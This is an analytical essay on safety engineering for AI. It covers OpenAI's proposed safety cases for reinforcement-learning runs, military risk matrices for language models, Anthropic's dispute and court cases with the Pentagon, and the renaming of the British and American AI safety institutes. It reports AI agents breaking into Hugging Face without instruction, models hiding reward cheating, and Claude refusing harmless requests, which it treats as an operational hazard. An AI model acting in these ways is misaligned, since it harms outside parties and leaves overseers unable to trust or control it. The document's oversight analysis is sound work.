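On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed safety documentation for reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The first AI safety cases had mostly left this stage out. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, before any release, so a safety case that began at release would have come too late.

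OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally this would be a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can yet be as rigorous as the aviation or nuclear industries, because each new level of ability brings complex, unplanned behavior.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, the way staff run the training, and investigations when a model misbehaves. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of what the documentation would have to show:

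- The developer has checked the training tasks, partly by hand, so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating.
- It measures how often the model recognizes a test, and has set a level at which the run must stop.
- It has attacked its own sealed-off computers to look for ways out.
- It keeps records of what the agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- A monitoring system can alert a person and pause the run before the model does harm.

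An engineer would approve of most of this. A training run is also a much easier subject for a safety case than a general-purpose model, because it takes place on known computers, under known staff, and for a limited time. The developer can list the losses, such as damage to another company's network, and the hazards, such as an agent with access to the internet. The developer might then claim that no agent will reach an outside computer during the run, which is far more definite than "no catastrophic impact".

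The proposal largely answers Feakins and colleagues' objection, at least for one part of development, because it covers how the developer trains the model and responds when something goes wrong. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express, and do not cover use inside the company or release to the public. The first AI safety cases concentrated on release and paid too little attention to training, so a developer could follow the guidelines and write a safety case of that kind without connecting the two.

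In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must go through a safety review before each new stage. Feakins and colleagues would want more than separate reviews. They criticize making a separate safety case for one stage of training, because a choice made at one stage can cause problems at another. For example, a model might learn during training to hide its cheating, so the people who review its release need to know how hard the training team looked for this.

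In September OpenAI used "safety case" for something it hoped to achieve, and seven weeks later it used the term for a process it had introduced. OpenAI may have worked fast, or it may have lowered its standard for using the term. Outsiders could tell which by reading one of the cases with sensitive details removed. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

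The proposal does not resolve Khlaaf and West's objection. OpenAI would write the documentation, choose the level at which a run must stop, and decide whether the argument is good enough. No regulator has to approve the case, whereas one would have to for a British nuclear plant.

OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. It has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, and said that any decision to let AI improve itself without people must depend on informed democratic choices. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that OpenAI's leaders wrote in December that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments might do. A shared standard of evidence would make two companies' safety cases easier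 to compare. Someone would still have to decide what probability of an escape from a training run is acceptable, and the people whose computers an agent might attack have so far had no say in that.

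## Language models in military use

The American armed forces have written rules about who may accept a risk on other people's behalf. The rank required depends on the level of risk, which engineers look up in a matrix in the system safety standard MIL-STD-882E. The current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Slides from NDIA, an association of defense companies, show the matrix, with severity across the top.

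| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A language model might translate intercepted radio messages for a team choosing targets. The hazard is a target list that includes a house full of civilians, and its severity is catastrophic because people could die. If the model reverses the meaning of one message in 2,000, and 200 messages a month contribute to targeting, a dangerous mistranslation occurs about every ten months. If military linguists catch 49 of every 50, one gets past them about every 42 years. That is unlikely but possible over ten years of service, which fits the standard's description of "remote". Remote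 probability and catastrophic severity together make the risk serious.

NDIA (2014) quotes a 2013 Pentagon instruction on who must accept each level of risk. A program manager can accept low and medium risks, but serious risks go to the executive above the program manager and high risks to the service's top acquisition official. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes two rules from the standard itself. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, and officials must accept the risk again if experience in the field shows that it has changed.

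If the linguists in the translation example got busier and caught only four of every five dangerous errors, one would get past them about every four years. The risk would then be high, and a more senior official would have to accept it, even though nobody had changed the model. The people in the house would have no say in that decision, although the user representative would.

The standard deals with accidents, so it does not count the deaths that a weapon is meant to cause. Those are covered by the laws of war, which forbid attacks that target civilians or are likely to harm them out of proportion to the military gain. The standard treats human control as a protection, since it requires more rigorous development for software that controls a hazard by itself than for software that only advises a person.

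### Starr's limits for nuclear power

The matrix ranks risks but does not set how many deaths a country should tolerate from a new technology. Khlaaf and West think elected bodies and regulators should decide this before the armed forces adopt language models. Their precedent is nuclear power, particularly the work of Chauncey Starr.

Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper limit and a design target for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to each person. The limit was 100 deaths per million people, or one in 10,000, and the target was one in 100 million. The gap between them left room for error, because engineers can only estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by calculation.

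Khlaaf and West's footnote equates the second figure, one in 100 million, with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but it should be 0.01. The error comes from the abstract of Starr's paper, which they quote accurately. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the American nuclear regulator, repeats it. Starr also describes the target as about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. If that risk is about one in a million a year, a common estimate, he meant one in 100 million and got the death rate wrong. In a population of 300 million, one in 100 million would mean three deaths a year, and 0.1 per million would mean 30.

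The regulator did not adopt either figure. It held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and invited public comment in 1982. It began a trial of a revised policy in 1983 and adopted a final one in 1986. Under the 1983 version, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. At the time, accidents killed roughly five in 10,000 Americans a year.

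| Limit | Yearly risk of death per person | Deaths a year per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| The regulator's goal for sudden deaths near a plant | About 1 in 2 million | About 0.5 |
| Starr's design target | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

Khlaaf and West's view of how a democracy should set a limit gets more support from this history than from Starr's own proposal. In 1981 Starr worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund. According to the NRC history, he relied heavily on the industry's self-interest, because a company that wants to protect an expensive plant may demand more safety than the public would. He wanted the regulator to set rules for features that protect only the public, such as the containment building, and to check that companies followed good practice. Today's AI laboratories could make a similar argument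 about their reputations.

The regulator also left sabotage out of its nuclear safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. An army always has an enemy who wants its equipment to fail, so even a well-chosen numerical goal for accidents would leave out much of the military risk.

### Whose deaths count, and how

Khlaaf and West also take from Starr a distinction between two ways of adding up harm. One counts the total harm to society. The other gives extra weight to harm that falls heavily on one person, so it treats a year's disability for one person as worse than a day's disability for each of 365 people. Starr thought that democracies use both methods, while autocracies and military organizations rely too much on the total.

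In war, counting total lives saved and lost can give the opposite answer from limiting each person's risk. If a targeting tool shortened a campaign and saved 500 lives but wrongly killed 50 people in one valley, it would pass on the total. A limit on individual risk might rule it out, because people in that valley would bear most of the danger. A commander has good reasons to prefer the total, which is one argument for letting a legislature choose the method.

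Khlaaf and West mainly fear that AI companies will set the limits, including how many deaths are acceptable. They want public bodies that bring together legislatures, judges and civil society to do this instead, and they admit that agreement could take decades. Armed forces will not wait that long, so a legislature could start with a single use, such as translation for targeting, and ask for a measured error rate.

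They also reject average human performance as a limit, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on the average alone. But if tired analysts misidentify 4 percent of targets and the same analysts with a model misidentify 2 percent, a commander would be wrong to ignore the improvement.

### What a benchmark leaves out

Military engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that it does its job in the conditions where people will use it. A translation model could pass verification by translating 98 percent of a set of test sentences correctly. To validate it, engineers would need to test it on noisy radio messages in the local dialect, with slang, code words and speakers who interrupt one another.

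According to Khlaaf and West, general benchmarks do neither job because they are not based on a military specification or tied to a particular setting. A high score on puzzles or exam questions may show that a model is capable, but an officer cannot use it to estimate how many messages the model will misread.

Errors can also build up. Suppose one model transcribes a call, another translates it, a third program matches the speaker to a name and a fourth finds his address, and each is right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the final address is right only 81 percent of the time. Khlaaf and West describe Israeli forces using language models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, despite evidence that such models do poorly in Arabic, and feeding the results to other targeting systems. Another Israeli program estimated how many civilians were in an area from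 the phones connected to nearby cell towers. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none.

Khlaaf and West rely on press investigations for these accounts, and the Israeli military has said that its analysts check each target independently. Khlaaf and West also go too far when they write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, since language models often handle questions that nobody has asked before. Their demand for field tests doesn't depend on that claim.

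They criticize the Pentagon for doing the opposite. It set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate such models. The task force looked at their general capabilities and ended with the creation of a new office for rapid experiments with users. In 2023, the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

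### The Air Force's 90 percent

A US Air Force test of a targeting system shows what can happen when conditions change. Defense One first reported the test in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine picked up in December 2021. The report does not say that officials believed the system was 90 percent accurate until they found that the true figure was 25 percent, although the story is easy to retell that way.

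The system was an experimental program that recognized targets in sensor data, not a language model. It first received data from a sensor aimed at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor used to find several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data. The 90 percent figure was the program's confidence in its answers. Nobody had measured an accuracy of 90 percent, and nothing in the report suggests that officials believed the program was that accurate.

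The true story is more useful to an engineer than the retold one because it shows that a human check that depends on the program's confidence fails when the program is confident but wrong. For example, officers might review only the identifications in which the program has less than 80 percent confidence. If it gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and 75 are wrong, all 75 errors get past the review.

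The test is weak evidence for any broader claim. Simpson gave no sample size, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the figure does not show which change caused the poor result. He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls systems of this kind brittle. Armies will find the problem hard to fix because they have far fewer pictures of Chinese missiles than carmakers have of pedestrians.

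### The two uses Anthropic refused

Classified military systems already used Anthropic's models when the company's dispute with the Pentagon began. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that cites Al Jazeera, American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions in its contracts, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these phrases and the following dates from a court's opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February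 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth determined under two separate laws that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government also told other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. Anthropic says the measures cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

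Amodei's public argument against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He said that current models were not dependable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger both troops and civilians. An engineer would see this as a limit on the operating context, like the rule that the braking system SMIRK may run only in daylight. A model that misreads one message in 2,000 may be acceptable only if linguists check its output.

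The ban on mass surveillance is harder to fit into the engineering sense of safety, because a surveillance program can work as designed and injure nobody. It becomes a safety matter only if the people responsible count harm to privacy or political freedom as a loss, as the hazard analysis of Codex did when it included violations of human rights. Anthropic counted such harm, while the Pentagon either did not or thought the law already dealt with it.

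Defense officials can reasonably argue that a supplier has no voters and may not know what an operation is for, while the government is accountable to Congress and the courts. Starr's principle that technologists should measure risks and leave the decision to others supports the Pentagon's position. But he also distrusted military organizations that decide alone, and Congress had not set a limit for either side to follow.

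In a television interview on 20 November, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as asking, "Who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" Battlefield management and weapons development are much broader categories than the two prohibitions in the court's opinion. He may have had Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms in mind.

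### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI was already involved in military work. Khlaaf and West cite its 2024 partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defenses against drones.

The 2026 agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models in classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the models could not be used to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said it would keep the models in the cloud, run its own safeguards, and involve staff with security clearances. Within days, after criticism, it added more explicit wording about surveillance.

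The two companies' stated limits look almost the same, but they differ in what happens when the law permits something. OpenAI's published wording ruled out independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires a human in control. The main policy on such weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban them, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic wanted its prohibitions to hold regardless of the policy. OpenAI kept more influence through its own safeguards and staff, which might matter more in practice than a contract clause, though outsiders cannot see how they work on a classified network.

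### The court rulings

The two laws led to two lawsuits. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found the designation "illegal and baseless" and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but forbids the wider punishment.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. The law in this case covers "any person", while the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It also held that the order was a response to the refused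 contract term, not to the company's public statements about AI safety.

Evidence about reliability persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the Pentagon feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

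On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. A think tank close to the president opposed the request and cited the company's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. The administration also opposed it, on 18 November. Two days later the request was still undecided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to it, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. According to the latest public reports, the Washington designation was in force at the start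 of December and the California one was blocked.

### When a refusal is the hazard

A safety engineer would take the Pentagon's fear seriously. If a unit under fire needs a message translated and the model refuses, the system has failed, like a brake that doesn't engage. The refusal could contribute to a death, even if a laboratory's test would count it as a success.

At the refusal rates Anthropic measured on harmless civilian requests, a headquarters that sent 2,000 similar requests a day would get about 14 refusals from Claude Opus 4.6 and about one from Claude Mythos Preview. Military requests are more likely to look dangerous, but the military version has different terms and training, so the actual number could be higher or lower.

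Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers would estimate that figure from the unit's own requests and then look for a remedy, such as a second model or a linguist on call. If deaths from refusals remained a remote possibility, the risk would count as serious, but an official could still accept it. The appeals court did not need a probability, because it asked whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and resolved doubts in the government's favor. It also accepted that no milder measure was available. The ruling establishes that the Pentagon may exclude Claude, but it is poor evidence that Claude is less reliable than the models that replace it.

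The dispute also shows a conflict between the two meanings of safety. Under the order of protection in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a limit built into the model is better than one that exists only in a contract, because people can ignore a contract. But a built-in limit can also stop a lawful operation by mistake. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse nothing and relied on its contract, it would give the Pentagon a more dependable tool but weaken the public's safeguard.

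The conflict would be smaller if the surrounding system, rather than the model, enforced the limit. A weapon that cannot fire until an officer turns a key would satisfy a ban on full autonomy, even if the model inside it answered every question. This approach would not help with surveillance, where the answers themselves cause the harm.

### Human review and harm to civilians

Both companies' limits on weapons depend on a person making the final decision, and so do many officers' arguments for using AI at all. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, the general who led the service's battle-network programs, argues that operators can second-guess a model when its use is restricted. They still have a fair idea of what the answer to a narrow task should look like, so their judgment works as a safety net. This reasoning is sound engineering,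 but it also counts against general-purpose use, where operators often don't know what the answer should look like.

Human checks on AI output weaken as the work speeds up. In a 2025 Air Force exercise, staff produced three plans for a strike in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, which relays a story from Breaking Defense. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. If an officer needs five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes 50 minutes and removes most of the speed advantage, so a commander who wants to keep that advantage has to accept quicker checks.

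The more targets software proposes, the less time officers have to review each one. Ten officers who each have eight hours to review 300 proposed targets can spend 16 minutes on each. If the software proposes 3,000, they have 96 seconds for each. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defense institute, says that the United States struck targets in Iran in 2026 at a faster rate than in any earlier campaign in its modern history, seemingly because its forces had adopted AI so widely. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support those operations even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Faster strikes do not prove that reviewers were careless, and precise weapons may kill fewer civilians than the alternatives, but finding out requires a count of the dead.

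Civilians hardly appear in the legal dispute. The courts weighed Anthropic's rights, the Pentagon's authority and the danger of a refusal, and neither law addresses how many bystanders a model might help to kill. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's center for protecting civilians by about 90 percent and reduced the team that assesses civilian casualties for American forces in the Middle East from ten people to one. The next month his deputy made Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for targeting, a permanent program and told every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

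Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers depend on reports from the field to learn that a risk is greater than they first thought. In the translation example, they would learn that the risk was high rather than serious only if somebody visited the house, found out who had lived there and traced the mistake to a radio message. One assessor for a whole region could not do that for many strikes.

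## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

In late 2023 Britain and the United States each set up a civilian AI Safety Institute to test the most capable AI models. Both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025, when the British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Critics accuse companies of borrowing the word "safety" without the methods behind it. The renaming makes it possible to compare the institutes' work before and after they stopped using the word in their names.

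### The institutes before 2025

The British institute grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised research on risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, the institute, which was not a regulator, would evaluate four kinds of risk: misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control.

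The American institute belonged to NIST, the standards agency. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) described a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

### Paris and Munich

On 11 February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that his subject was AI opportunity rather than AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier summit (Vance 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The remark about "hand-wringing about safety" that Khlaaf and West quote comes from this speech. Vance also connected safety with censorship, saying that he wanted to protect children from online predators but objected to governments stopping adults from reading opinions that those governments regard as misinformation. Near the end he said that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window, but focus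 matters".

Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*.

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced his institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. His department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and a closer partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory.

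In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. Loss of control remained one of the institute's concerns. Kyle said its scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

Kyle dropped bias because he thought the institute's staff should not be the ones to decide about it. They were scientists, he said, and "not politicians – nor should they be". In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination.

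Kyle said that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. Britain may instead have changed the name to please Washington, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. The dates fit, and so does the mention of freedom of speech, which was Vance's concern and does not appear beside bias and misinformation in the 2023 promise.

### The American version

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American change on 3 June. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure to the country's "national security standards". He used the word "safety" only in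 the institute's old name.

CAISI stayed within NIST and would still evaluate models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked it to compare American AI with that of adversaries, search foreign systems for backdoors (hidden ways in), and assess the state of international competition. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This task fits awkwardly with testing, because other countries would have good reason to doubt the findings of a body that also opposes their regulations.

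Lutnick did not tell CAISI to drop any subject, but his list omits privacy, workforce skills and loss of control. On a strict reading, "demonstrable" would exclude the risk of a model escaping human control, because in June 2025 nobody could point to a case outside an experiment. Safety engineers, by contrast, try to find hazards before they cause an accident.

| | British institute | American institute |
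|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | No subject by name, though several earlier ones are absent |
| Kept | Weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards, loss of control | Evaluations of dangerous abilities, a home within NIST |
| Added | Criminal misuse, a leading role in testing models from any country | Foreign AI systems, international competition, opposition to foreign regulation |
| Reason given | A focus on serious risks to security | An end to censorship and regulation that limit innovators |

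### Had the work already narrowed?

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", although the same announcement ruled out work on bias and added a team. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since it opened, said its focus had been on security "from the start". Both statements can be true only if the institute had already been doing little about bias.

The record mostly supports them. Before the institute opened, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* said that misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation were best left to existing international and domestic processes. The institute's early plans did include effects on society, along with misuse and autonomous systems. But by its own summary, its first technical results covered models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards.

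After the renaming, the institute published a research agenda that was broader than its new name suggests. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, society's resilience and AI's influence on people's opinions, and reports a growing emphasis on alignment and control. The institute thus gave more attention to alignment, which is close to the center of what laboratories mean by safety, after dropping "safety" from its name. Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published* quotes the institute still describing its work as "AI safety and security research".

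By May 2026 AISI had published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had also found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. Another report that month was about whether AI systems would become harder for people to oversee, a danger that can arise without a criminal or enemy. The clearest new work was on crime. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported in July that the institute was recruiting someone to lead its criminal misuse research.

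So the British institute's work changed much less than its name. The subject it publicly dropped had already been a minor part of its work, at least in its technical results, and research on how AI influences opinions overlaps with research on misinformation.

Observers disagreed about the American change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents it as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) sees a turn away from reducing long-term risks and toward speed and global competition. Lutnick's list partly supports both views, since it has the institute still testing models but for a different purpose.

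Neither government gave a budget or headcount when it announced the new name, though those figures might have settled the question. Kyle claimed that Britain had the world's largest government team for this work. Axios reported that the American institute faced possible staff cuts several months before Lutnick renamed it. By mid-2026 the British institute had moved from Kyle's old department to the Cabinet Office, where it described its mission, in terms that would have suited either name, as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

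### With an attacker and without one

In engineering, safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from people who intend harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes the same division for AI. A safe system avoids causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain, while a secure one withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

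They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may change a digit, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation. A typical 16-bit checksum would miss only about one random error in 65,000. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can change the message and attach a new checksum that matches it, and Bob won't notice. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

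The example shows why engineers have kept the two fields separate. A protection that almost never fails by chance may fail every time against someone who understands it, so an accident rate is a poor guide to the risk of an attack.

Lin and colleagues count both bias and misaligned goals as safety problems, because neither requires an attacker. The British AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit but kept misaligned goals, so its remit does not follow their division between safety and security.

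Kyle also uses "security" differently from Lin and colleagues. They define it as protecting an AI system from attackers, while Kyle wanted to protect the country from people who misuse AI. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a polite email about an overdue bill has not attacked its data, algorithms or operations, so by Lin and colleagues' definition the chatbot remains secure even if the fraudster uses the email to steal from a pensioner. However, they also list preventing deliberate misuse among the tasks of security.

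Vance ended his speech in Paris by describing how he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He compared AI to such weapons, which he called "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The comparison works for deliberate misuse, such as fraud and cyberattacks, but it leaves out the hospital's dose tool, which can harm patients even when the doctors using it mean well.

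Safety and security overlap when an attack causes an accident. Lin and colleagues give the example of someone who takes control of a driverless car, which then crashes. The takeover is a security breach and the crash is a safety failure, but the passenger's injuries are the same as if the brakes had failed.

In the hospital, the patient received 308 milligrams instead of 140 because the weight field had no unit label. The dose would have been the same whether a technician forgot the label or an intruder deleted it. If the hospital had a safety team that studied accidents and a security team that guarded against stolen records, each might assume that the other had checked the weight field.

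Leveson's method starts from losses, so the division matters less. The engineers list the overdose once, then look for both accidental and deliberate causes. Some controls work against both. At the waterworks, a relief valve keeps the main from bursting whether an intruder or a tired operator sets the pressure too high, while a password stops only the intruder. Engineers still need different evidence to judge how likely each cause is, because an intruder can study the controls and try again.

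Intent is also a poor way to separate safety from security when the attacker is an AI agent. If an agent breaks into a company's network without instructions from anyone, Lin and colleagues' definitions count its misaligned goal as a safety problem, yet the company's security staff have to stop the agent. OpenAI's agents put Hugging Face in this position in July 2026.

### Had the word grown too wide?

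Albergotti had warned of political trouble eleven months before the British change. He wrote that "AI safety" had come to cover everything from human extinction to the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures. One person at a meeting of White House advisers feared that if the term covered both content moderation and biological weapons, conservatives would begin to think of it as "woke AI". Albergotti thought this would make success less likely on every subject the term covered.

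He compared the situation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety agency. Nobody expects it to also prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told him that this danger and unfair bank loans are different problems and need different names.

Events since then fit the warning fairly well. Kyle treated bias as a question for politicians, and Vance and Lutnick both spoke of censorship. But Vance also dismissed worries about safety in general, and Lutnick complained about misuse of the term "national security", so the American institute might have been renamed even if "safety" had kept a narrower meaning. In Britain, the description of the institute had broadened, but its technical work had not.

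Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had used a broad definition of "safety" from the beginning, and that Britain had tried to narrow it in 2023 to technical questions about future AI. Albergotti, by contrast, says that for most of the past decade a small group used the term for catastrophic risks. Both may be right about the people they have in mind. Nelson's account also supports Hogarth's claim that the institute's focus was narrow before 2025.

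Other critics saw the renaming as a retreat. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was disappointed that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The fact-checking organization Full Fact also objected. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), by contrast, describes the new name as a sign of a broader mandate covering both safety and security. The research agenda gives that description some support, but a broader mandate is hard to reconcile with a ministerial announcement that ruled subjects out.

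Albergotti's comparison is a good argument for dividing the work, as long as someone else does the rest. The United States has a separate agency for discrimination at work. Kyle pointed to a program that supports new remedies and to efforts to promote responsible use of AI, but as he described them, neither would test the most capable models for bias.

Bias can also be an ordinary physical danger. Suppose a tenth of the hospital's patients have notes translated from another language. The model misplaces the decimal point in 5.5 of every 10,000 doses for these patients and in 0.5 of every 10,000 for everyone else. The overall rate is still one in 10,000, but these patients receive 55 percent of the wrong doses. A test for bias or a careful hazard analysis could find this disparity, but a test of whether the model can help with a nerve agent could not.

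Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, similarly told Axios that problems should not be sorted too rigidly into bias and content. He also doubted that the new names would matter much, because he thought everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway".

### What safety engineers gained and lost

Both institutes mainly tested models rather than judging products in use by the losses they could cause, so their results concerned safety in the AI laboratories' sense. A hospital that wanted to know how often a dose tool would injure a patient would have learned little from either institute, before or after the 2025 renamings. The British institute came closest to engineering practice in its research on safety cases.

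The renaming gave engineers a less misleading name. A buyer who reads that the "AI Safety Institute" has tested a model may well think that government engineers found it safe. The new name has a similar problem, since a buyer could think that a product tested by the AI Security Institute can't be hacked.

The renamed institutes may have become less open. Aviation became safer partly because investigators publish what they learn from crashes, so that other airlines can avoid the same mistakes. Security services publish less, because an enemy can use what they reveal. Kyle said that Britain would share its test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly, and AISI says that it cannot publish all its methods and research objectives. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since criminals could use a description of how to get around a model's safeguards. Secrecy is harder to justify for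 findings about ordinary errors, such as a model confusing pounds with kilograms.

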